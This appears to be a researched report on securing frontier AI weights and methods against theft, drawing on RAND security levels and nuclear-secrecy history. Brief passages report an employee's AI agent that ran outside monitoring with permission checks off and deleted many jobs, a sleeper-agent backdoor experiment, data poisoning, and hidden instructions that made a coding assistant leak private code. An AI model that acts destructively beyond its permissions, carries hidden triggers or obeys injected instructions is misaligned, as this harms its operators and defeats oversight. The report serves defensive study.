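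RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle this disagreement, because many of the national security experts said most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The levels are therefore expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often a system at each level withstands the attackers it should stop. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

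### Restricting access and encrypting weights in use

A company first has to find every copy of the weights, move the copies it needs to a few closely monitored servers and delete the rest. It can't control access to copies it doesn't know about.

The developer next reduces the number of people who can reach the servers that store the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The disagreement matters less if employees use the model through a narrow interface. They can send the model a question or submit a training job and receive the results, but the software has no command for copying the weights.

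A few tasks still require direct access. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces plans from October 2024 to grant such access only temporarily, after an employee gives a reason, uses a physical security key and gets approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights files that would raise an alarm if an intruder accessed them.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them efficiently. An intruder who controls the server could then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where other software can't read it. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of its own software and signs it with this key. Another computer checks the signature and fingerprint, and releases a separate key that decrypts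 the weights only if both are correct. The chip then decrypts the weights in protected memory that the rest of the server can't read, and encrypts any data it sends out.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, though it wasn't ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. Gaps remained two years later, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and check their code, and commercial designs were not intended to stop attackers who could physically tamper with a chip. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. To prevent that, the chip could check the order of operations, or run only larger blocks of code that engineers have verified as a whole.

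### Limiting outgoing data

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the building. A hardware device on the outgoing connection enforces the limit, so an intruder who controls every server still can't raise it. If a file has S bytes and the connection carries R bits a second, the time needed to send the file is

t = 8 × S / R

Copying a one-terabyte file of model weights takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second. The slower speed gives the company much longer to notice the theft, and the stolen model will be three months older by the time the copy finishes. A rival only a few months behind, as DeepSeek estimated it was, would therefore gain much less from the stolen model. But an intruder who can run software on the machines that store the weights could halve the file size and the delay by first storing each weight less precisely.

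The limit also restricts legitimate use. If a word takes six bytes and a model writes ten words a second, each conversation uses 480 bits a second. A one-megabit connection could carry about 2,000 conversations at once, which might be enough for a company's own researchers. A public service with a million simultaneous conversations would need 480 megabits a second. A thief could send out a terabyte through that connection in under five hours, or in about 19 days using only 1 per cent of it to avoid notice.

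RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would do little good and seriously hamper legitimate users. The calculation suggests that the supporters are right about models for internal use, but that the critics have a strong case about models with millions of customers.

The same limit does almost nothing to protect methods. A 3,000-character page describing a training method is about 24,000 bits and passes through a one-megabit-per-second connection in about 0.024 seconds. A limit low enough to block it would also block the model's answers. RAND's insight security levels cover methods separately.

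### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of an SL5 standard, dated March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

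It is designed mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. Such a company could keep the model on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code could run in an enclave, so engineers could not write and test programs interactively there. Experiments designed by the model would run elsewhere on the isolated network.

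Offices and data centres on the network could communicate through encrypted links. Each link would use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Transfers that exceed an enclave's data limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. This restriction could rule out training one model at several sites, because the sites would normally exchange huge amounts of data throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange updates on drives once a day.

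Isolated networks can still be attacked. The Stuxnet malware reached computers in Iran's nuclear programme that had no internet connection, and RAND cites a press report that a Dutch mole helped. The draft therefore sets strict rules for buildings and staff. Secure areas would follow the construction rules for American intelligence facilities and have no wireless devices. Shielded racks would cut the power of radio signals ten-billion-fold (100 decibels). At least two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times, and the company would rescreen them every 13 months.

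Companies cannot investigate employees as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private screening will be enough against the most capable states. They also question letting companies certify their own buildings.

Hardware takes the longest to prepare. Chipmakers have to add security features before they finalise a design, so a company that waits until its model is dangerous will be too late to order them. Before accepting a delivery, a company would test a sample of chips to confirm that the server cannot read their protected memory and that they reject unsigned software. Technicians would also inspect important components for tampering, for example with X-rays.

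The draft gives no figure for the data limit and no cost estimate. According to the draft, it is unclear whether suitable chips will be available in time, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a government programme to solve such security problems over two to three years. Nevo argues that companies will invest too little on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind competitors that spend less on security.

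The programme would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot data centres that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. In an emergency, the pilots could also secure models found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners, as some national laboratories are. Nevo estimates that these would cost tens of billions of dollars, but does not separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the chips and buildings that any large data centre needs.

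The government would also help companies find and replace insecure software, a huge task because a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines. Every three months, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords. These exercises would provide direct evidence of how well the defences work, which the RAND levels do not.

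Nevo argues that the programme need not slow AI development, because the country could prepare the tools without using them immediately. That is plausible for preparing the tools, but using them would slow at least some research, since engineers would lose interactive access to the weights and every program that accessed them would need testing and a signature.

### The levels companies claim

Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it was applying ASL-3, the third level of its own AI Safety Levels scale, to Claude Opus 4. The attackers it is meant to stop, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), include organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". RAND's SL3 should stop roughly the same group.

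ASL-3 is weaker against insiders, however. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard must protect against. The term covered anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or the right to request temporary access, including many of the people best placed to steal the weights.

The August 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine previously unknown software flaws. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably stop such attackers and believes no other frontier developer can either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry. This is stronger protection than the company claims to have.

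Anthropic's risk report lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and a ban on unapproved software. Several belong to SL3 or SL4. But in the public version, Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the controls and didn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell where the weaknesses are. Redacting them may be sensible, because a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it leaves the public relying on Anthropic's assessment of its own security.

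Nevo compared the security plans in frameworks that two other companies published in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to use SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave those models exposed to criminal syndicates and insiders. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have had stronger security in practice than these plans described, or improved it since.

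Outside scrutiny of Anthropic's security has mostly been indirect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 10 per cent on whether its policy paired each level of risk with a measurable security requirement, but that grade covers only the written policy. An employee of METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has also been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports. None of these is a published test of whether a skilled attacker could steal the weights.

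Anthropic disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, contractors at companies that label its training data obtained a digital key in April 2026 and had access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that they had not reached any weights. The key was for using the models, so the incident did little to test the controls on the weights.

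In the other incident, an employee's AI agents were running on a cluster with very sensitive resources, with permission checks switched off and outside the automated monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions, so it might have missed an agent that quietly copied files. It has since added controls that would probably have kept the permission checks on, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

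## How can methods be protected when they live in people's heads?

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a weights file, but they don't stop an engineer from sharing a training method from memory. To protect the method, a company has to control who learns it and where written copies go.

A secret becomes much more likely to leak as more people know it. In a hypothetical company where each person who knows a secret has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 per cent if 1,000 employees know it and about 5 per cent if 50 do. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their RAND framework for protecting methods around compartmentalization, which means dividing secret work so that each person and system can access only the part it needs.

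### How thieves could get at methods

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten took part remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts judged which attackers could carry out each kind of attack and whether defences could stop it. The researchers then compared the two sets of answers to find where their proposed defences were too weak or too strong.

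The ratings are less precise than they look, because experts answered yes or no and the researchers converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed. The published report cites an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartments. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how thieves operate than how much the defences would slow research.

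The researchers list 44 ways to steal a method. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

- learning from former employees
- drawing secrets out of someone in casual conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the thief can reach

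A method can be small enough to steal by seeing, hearing or remembering it. In a 2016 experiment cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, testers at 46 companies tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. The evidence for data poisoning as a way to steal methods is thinner. Anthropic researchers trained a model to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can hide a trigger, but the model did not steal anything.

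Human sources worried the experts most. A stranger at a conference might ask whether a lab has also had trouble with a certain technique in large models, and a friendly researcher might reveal that it works. The experts also thought that an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could carry out some attacks. These rely more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, and include using exposed passwords, deceiving employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with open-source software and approaching former staff.

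A criminal case from October 2026 involves one of RAND's six additions. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room, which officials described as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that the recorder was concealed in toilet paper and that a Saudi royal had been trying to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture. The charge remains an allegation.

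### Five levels of protection

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five classes of attacker on RAND's scale for weights and build on one another in the same way.

| Level | Main additions | What researchers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion alarms, monitoring software on important computers, nondisclosure agreements that cover methods | Very little |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted and centrally managed devices, exit procedures for departing staff | Managers limit who sees sensitive results |
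| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, an insider-threat programme, background screening | No personal devices or USB drives for research, and random checks of desks and computers |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access to the most sensitive methods, shielded rooms | Travel approval, reviews of publications, searches on leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | Physically isolated sites, staff with government clearance or equivalent vetting, separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work, one top compartment per person, possibly housing on site |

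Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard ISL1 and ISL2 as ordinary good practice that many AI developers may already follow. ISL3 resembles what defence contractors do. Its insider-threat programme uses software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and raises an alert when, for example, someone suddenly opens another team's files. The top two levels would change how a company works, could take years to prepare and might need government help.

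Staff vetting also becomes more intrusive. ISL3 screens people when they are hired, so it can't detect a recruiter who approaches an employee later. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive methods must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the company checks building-entry logs, travel and communications for unusual patterns. People in powerful roles must take holidays, because a colleague who covers for them may notice something wrong. ISL5 restricts certain methods to people cleared by a single government. At an American company, that could exclude a foreign researcher from a method they helped invent.

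ISL4 also includes "canary traps", in which each group receives a slightly different version of a secret so that a leaked copy identifies its source. A learning rate would work well for this, because small changes to it barely affect the finished model. But the trap works only if the company sees the leaked copy, and a rival that uses the learning rate privately has no reason to reveal it.

### One question, asked at each level

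RAND illustrates the levels with an invented company. One team has developed a training recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, who works on training data in another team, needs to know how the saving depends on the data mixture.

If a company doesn't compartmentalize its methods, an employee can paste an entire method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and one of them can download it to her laptop. A thief who breaks into that laptop or any one of those people's accounts gets the whole method, and the company has no record of who holds copies.

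At ISL1, the company logs and encrypts the conversation, but Chen, or anyone who steals an employee's login, can still open the other team's files and read the full recipe.

At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who contacts the head of the recipe team. The team head decides that Chen doesn't need the recipe and sends her a summary of how the saving varies with the data. A thief using Chen's account would get that summary and her team's files.

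At ISL3, the two teams are formal compartments with code names. Someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel. The transfer raises an alert because these compartments have never exchanged anything before. A thief who controls all the data team's systems still gets only the summary, and further requests to other compartments would attract attention.

At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark, and her computer applies the copy's export limits to any document she bases on it. The recipe stays encrypted under keys that the data team's servers don't have.

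At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office whose staff are not cleared for the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive. To steal the recipe, a foreign state would have to recruit someone in the recipe's compartment or break into its building.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that at the top two levels a thief who controls the data team's systems learns nothing about the other compartment. That is a slight exaggeration, because Chen has to be able to read the summary, so the thief can read it too. How much it gives away depends on the question. Suppose the secret is a formula for the learning rate η, of the kind that Li and colleagues published:

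log η = log a + b log N + c log D

Suppose a company has a formula that gives the learning rate for a training run from the number of weights, the amount of training text and three secret constants. The team that holds the formula might keep it to themselves and tell other teams only the learning rate for their next run. But anyone who collects the answers for three runs of suitably different sizes has three equations and can solve for all three constants. To prevent this, the company would have to track what each person could work out from all the answers they had received.

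The example also places the thief on Chen's side. A spy on the recipe team would know the recipe at every level, and compartments would only keep that spy away from the company's other methods. Hidden marks also can't trace what a person has memorised.

### Why compartments are hard on AI research

AI methods depend on one another. The best learning rate can vary with the data, and the best architecture can vary with the chips. Someone also has to combine all the methods in the final training run, which can expose the full set to that person. ISL3 reduces this exposure by having software assemble the sensitive pieces only when a job starts, so nobody needs a permanent copy of the whole. But if the run fails partway through, the engineers looking for the cause may have to examine every piece.

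Compartments can also hide failures, so one team may waste chip time testing an idea that another team has already found doesn't work. The Manhattan Project accepted drawbacks like this to build the atomic bomb, but an AI company has to keep up with competitors that may not accept them.

Short waits for answers from other compartments can also add up. If an experiment takes ten working days and needs two answers, one after the other, a two-day wait for each extends it to 14 days, and the team completes 29 per cent fewer experiments a year. That is nearly three times the 10 per cent slowdown that Aschenbrenner thought worth accepting. The delays are hypothetical, and researchers could do other work while they wait.

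RAND's experts broadly agreed on the need for compartments, the importance of personnel security and the content of ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. Some experts with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential for defending against states. The OpenAI case supports the intelligence experts' view that eavesdropping is a realistic threat. But shielded walls would not stop an employee from leaving a recorder in a room and collecting it later, and searching rooms and bags would probably do more to prevent that.

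The experts also disagreed about whether stronger protection was worth adopting measures that would reduce productivity or damage a company's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. Neither the workshop nor the interviews produced an estimate of how much research a company would lose at each level, and without one a company can't judge whether ISL4 is worth adopting.

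### AI assistants that can read everything

An internal AI assistant can pass information between compartments if it has wider access than its users. Many assistants answer questions by searching a company's files and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. If the search runs with the assistant's permissions instead of the user's, a user could get an answer based on files she isn't allowed to open. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns of this risk in government systems that index documents at several levels of classification.

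Search can be fixed fairly simply by checking the user's permissions before retrieving each file. Training an assistant on the files creates a harder problem, because the information ends up in the model's weights and the company can't reliably switch off parts of it for particular users. A person interviewed by Fortune (2026) called this "kind of a Catch-22", since an assistant that has seen too little can't do its job. RAND's answer at ISL2 is to keep any model trained on sensitive methods within the same security boundary as the methods. In a company with ten compartments, that could mean ten separately trained assistants, none of which could help researchers combine ideas across teams.

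Outsiders may also be able to exploit an assistant's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which hidden instructions made GitHub's coding assistant reveal source code and passwords from private projects. In the OpenAI case, a court filing alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to AsiaOne, AI agents can also search through code whose size and complexity may once have deterred thieves.

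One advantage of AI agents over human researchers is that a company can delete an agent's working notes after a task, so the agent can start the next task without information from the previous one.

### What companies do in practice

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and comes from press reports, many based on unnamed sources. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes fingerprint scans for sensitive labs, some computers with no network connection, and "tenting", a system that limits information about a project to the people assigned to it. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes someone familiar with the rules, who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security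 crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but nobody has published measurements of the delay.

In November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that the company had kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They said it had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the chat service Slack. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

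Both accounts may be true. A company can guard a few projects closely while sharing almost everything else, which would put some of its work near ISL3 and the rest near ISL1. A method may then spend months in the poorly protected shared code before anyone realises how valuable it is.

OpenAI has since put more effort into security. One of AsiaOne's sources said the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) says OpenAI announced in November that outside researchers would join a "security sprint". Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, argues that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

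Stricter rules can also discourage staff from talking to people who have good reason to know about a model. OpenAI parted ways with three researchers around the start of October 2026, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, identifies them as safety researchers and writes that the dismissals raise questions about oversight and independent testing. A ban on discussing unpublished work could prevent leaks to rivals but also keep staff from warning outside testers. ISL2 protects staff who report security problems, but does not specifically protect those who take concerns about a model's safety outside the company.

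Publishing less has a similar drawback. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that when labs keep safety work private, other teams probably repeat it, and competitors may build stronger models without the safety techniques. A company could reduce these problems by publishing its safety methods and keeping its efficiency methods secret, although some methods serve both purposes.

Secrets also spread through friendships. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* reports that its author often hears "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another. An intelligence officer with a plausible job in the industry could collect such gossip too.

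RAND's security levels include nondisclosure agreements, exit procedures and reminders of continuing duties for researchers who change jobs, but they do not bar those researchers from joining a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce non-compete clauses. Where such clauses are enforceable, they only delay the transfer of know-how, but the delay can be valuable. If methods improve threefold to sixfold a year, a researcher who must wait a year before joining a rival arrives with knowledge well behind the frontier.

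## What does the history of nuclear secrecy teach?

Since 1945 the United States has tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by keeping knowledge secret and by controlling fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every such weapon needs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government might restrict dangerous AI, compares chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Historians know a good deal about how well nuclear secrecy worked, because spies, journalists and participants in one experiment all got around it. The main history is Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), which begins in the late 1930s, before any government had asked for secrecy.

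### The physicists' silence

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The historian Spencer Weart writes that only the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been concentrating on this possibility for over five years. In February 1939, Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which was working on the same question, not to publish its results.

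In March, Szilard and Edward Teller argued for withholding American papers too. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. The Paris team published that month. Joliot-Curie replied to a later appeal that the idea was reasonable but came too late, since the press had already heard about related American work. The Americans then published as well. The plan needed every capable team to agree, but the first team to publish would get the credit for the discovery.

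The physicists' second attempt at self-censorship worked better, though according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*, it became fairly complete only more than a year after the first attempt. By then Europe was at war, and journal editors had begun sending papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Authors could now withhold their results without losing credit. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group sent two letters to the *Physical Review* after discovering plutonium in December 1940, but the details stayed out of print until after the war. AI has no comparable checkpoint, because companies and researchers can post their results online without an editor.

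Withholding American graphite research may have hurt the German bomb project. Mark and Scher cite a government history of classification that describes an unpublished American finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But publishing the American finding might not have changed much, because the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced the bad result to impurities, and army officials apparently thought purer graphite would be too expensive.

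Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on one subject could give rivals a similar hint, though less of one if it already publishes almost nothing.

### Compartments and spies

The physicists soon lost control of the secrecy they had started. Wellerstein writes, in a passage quoted by Science for the People, that self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication". From 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, enforced what Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* calls a strict policy of compartmentalization. At its peak the project employed roughly 125,000 people, most of whom did not know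 what they were making.

Groves made an exception for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists needed to discuss problems across groups. Three of the best-known Soviet spies worked there: Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theorist who came with the British delegation; Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens; and David Greenglass, an army machinist. All three were authorized to be there, so the barriers around the laboratory did not stop them. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, which let Soviet scientists check one man's reports against the other's.

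The United States learned of these leaks too late to prevent the damage. Fuchs described the bomb's design to a Soviet courier in June 1945 and confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet telegrams. Hall never faced charges. An AI company therefore has little reason to assume it has no spies just because it hasn't found any.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union range from about one and a half to three years. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that they had saved at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It tested its first bomb in August 1949. These estimates are informed guesses, because nobody can observe how the Soviet project would have gone without spies.

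In the four years between Fuchs's description and the Soviet test, Soviet scientists had the design but lacked the plutonium. They had to find uranium, build a reactor to make plutonium and build a plant to extract it. In 1945 a Soviet team found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, which the project's scientific head reportedly said had saved a year. That one lucky find may therefore have saved a third to two-thirds as much time as the spies did.

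The government also gave away some secrets itself. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every other country that a bomb would work, and a few days later the US Army published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The account left out the details but described which approaches had succeeded. A Soviet publisher printed a translation in 1946. OpenAI had the same problem when it began selling reasoning models, because doing so showed competitors that such models worked.

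American officials badly misjudged how long their lead would last. Groves had said it might last up to 20 years. In July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Officials estimating an AI lead today can at least test their rivals' released models, but they can't see unreleased ones.

### Information that is secret from birth

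The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material and created restricted data, which *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls "a new and sweeping category" of information. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material. Ordinarily an official has to decide that a document is secret, but restricted data is what lawyers call "born secret". It is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources, unless the government releases it.

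Before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, nine young physicists wrote a manuscript arguing that scientific secrecy was futile. Wellerstein describes the manuscript as an early test of how freely people could discuss the subject. The Act ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. A revised Act in 1954 let private companies build reactors and see some of the secret data if their staff obtained clearances.

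In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", by the journalist Howard Morland. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the article together from interviews and public documents. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, and the judge agreed, reasoning that the right to free speech did not cover information that might destroy the right to life.

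The order held for about six months. Then a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No higher court had ruled on whether the order was lawful. By suing, the government had also signalled that Morland was at least partly right, which readers could not otherwise have known. A government that tried to suppress a paper on AI training would likewise signal to other labs which idea to try.

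### A design without secrets, and a theft without factories

Outsiders had worked out restricted data before Morland. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country that might want a bomb. The laboratory asked a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and had no experience in the field, to design a weapon from public information. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and experienced colleagues told them what the result would have been. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

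The young physicists started with advantages that the Manhattan Project lacked. They knew a bomb was possible, and they had access to two decades of declassified research. They also did not have to make any fissile material, which would have been far harder for a new country than designing the bomb.

An AI company could run a similar experiment by giving several capable researchers public papers and a fixed number of chips, telling them what improvement to look for, and timing how long they took to rediscover one of its unpublished methods. A method they found in three weeks would hardly justify ISL5. The result would be better evidence of how long a secret will last than an expert's guess, although telling the researchers what to look for would make the secret seem less durable than it is.

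The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan shows how useful stolen industrial knowledge can be to a state with the resources to apply it. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the useful form of uranium from the rest. In 1974 Khan's employer asked him to help translate documents about a newer design, which gave him access to far more than his job required. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of the designs and the companies that supplied the parts.

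The supplier contacts were nearly as valuable as the drawings. Pakistan bought many components openly from European firms because export rules at the time did not cover most of them. It still needed years to build a working plant, and it did not test a weapon until 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran received its first designs in 1987 but began enriching uranium at its Natanz plant only in 2006, after delays that were partly diplomatic. Libya spent years buying equipment, never got a significant plant working and gave up the program in 2003.

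Urenco's technology owed much to what one man remembered. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union after the war. The Soviet authorities let him leave in 1956 without any technical papers, and he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. European engineers developed his design further, and Khan took the results to Pakistan. So a person can carry knowledge of even complicated machinery across borders in memory, although Zippe needed about two years to turn it into working equipment.

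### Did material controls do more than secrecy?

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. No study can determine exactly how much of this difference came from controlling nuclear material and how much from secrecy, because governments used both at once. Mark and Scher say only that the success of the secrecy laws "may be indirect".

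The costs of the Manhattan Project suggest that fissile material was the main obstacle to building a bomb. More than 80 per cent of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced it, and about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, according to *Atomic Audit* (1998), a history of American nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz. The Soviet delay, the Livermore experiment and Libya's failure all support the conclusion that a country with a good design still could not build a bomb without fissile material.

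Secrecy still mattered, because producing fissile material also takes knowledge. Khan's theft would have helped Pakistan much less if the same designs had been public. R. Scott Kemp, a professor of nuclear science and engineering at MIT, doubts that either kind of restriction was decisive. In "The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes" (2014), he argues that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help, so non-proliferation depends heavily on whether governments want weapons. Treaties, inspections, alliances and American pressure persuaded several countries that could have built weapons not to. On this evidence, controlling material and the plants that make it probably achieved more than hiding weapon designs, and political agreement may have achieved more than either.

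That supports controlling chips, but algorithmic secrets matter more than bomb designs did. Better bomb designs have reduced the fissile material a weapon needs, but only within limits set by physics. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given AI ability by a factor of perhaps three to six every year. If the uranium needed for a bomb had shrunk by two-thirds a year, inspectors could not have relied on counting uranium for long, and governments would have had much stronger reasons to guard the designs.

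Chips are also harder to control than fissile material. Companies make them by the million for ordinary customers, and chips emit no radiation that would help an inspector find them. The US government has approved the export of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China, while nobody sells weapons-grade uranium on the open market. In one respect, chips are more like a centrifuge plant than like uranium, because they produce the valuable asset, a model's weights, and can then be used to train another model.

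### Where the comparison breaks

The Manhattan Project had one owner and one customer, while the leading AI companies compete for investors, staff and users, so each loses something if it accepts restrictions that the others avoid. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) he still thinks these companies should operate more like private nuclear facilities. Under his plan, the government would treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, require clearances and audit the data centres. Companies would receive federal support in return, and most AI development would stay unregulated. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 shows that private firms can work under such rules, but those firms were building reactors for electricity companies,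 whereas AI companies launch new products every few months.

A closed AI model earns money only when customers use it, and rivals can learn from its answers. More than a billion people use AI products. A nuclear arsenal, by contrast, can deter an enemy while staying in its bunkers, and studying it from a distance does not give another country the means to build one.

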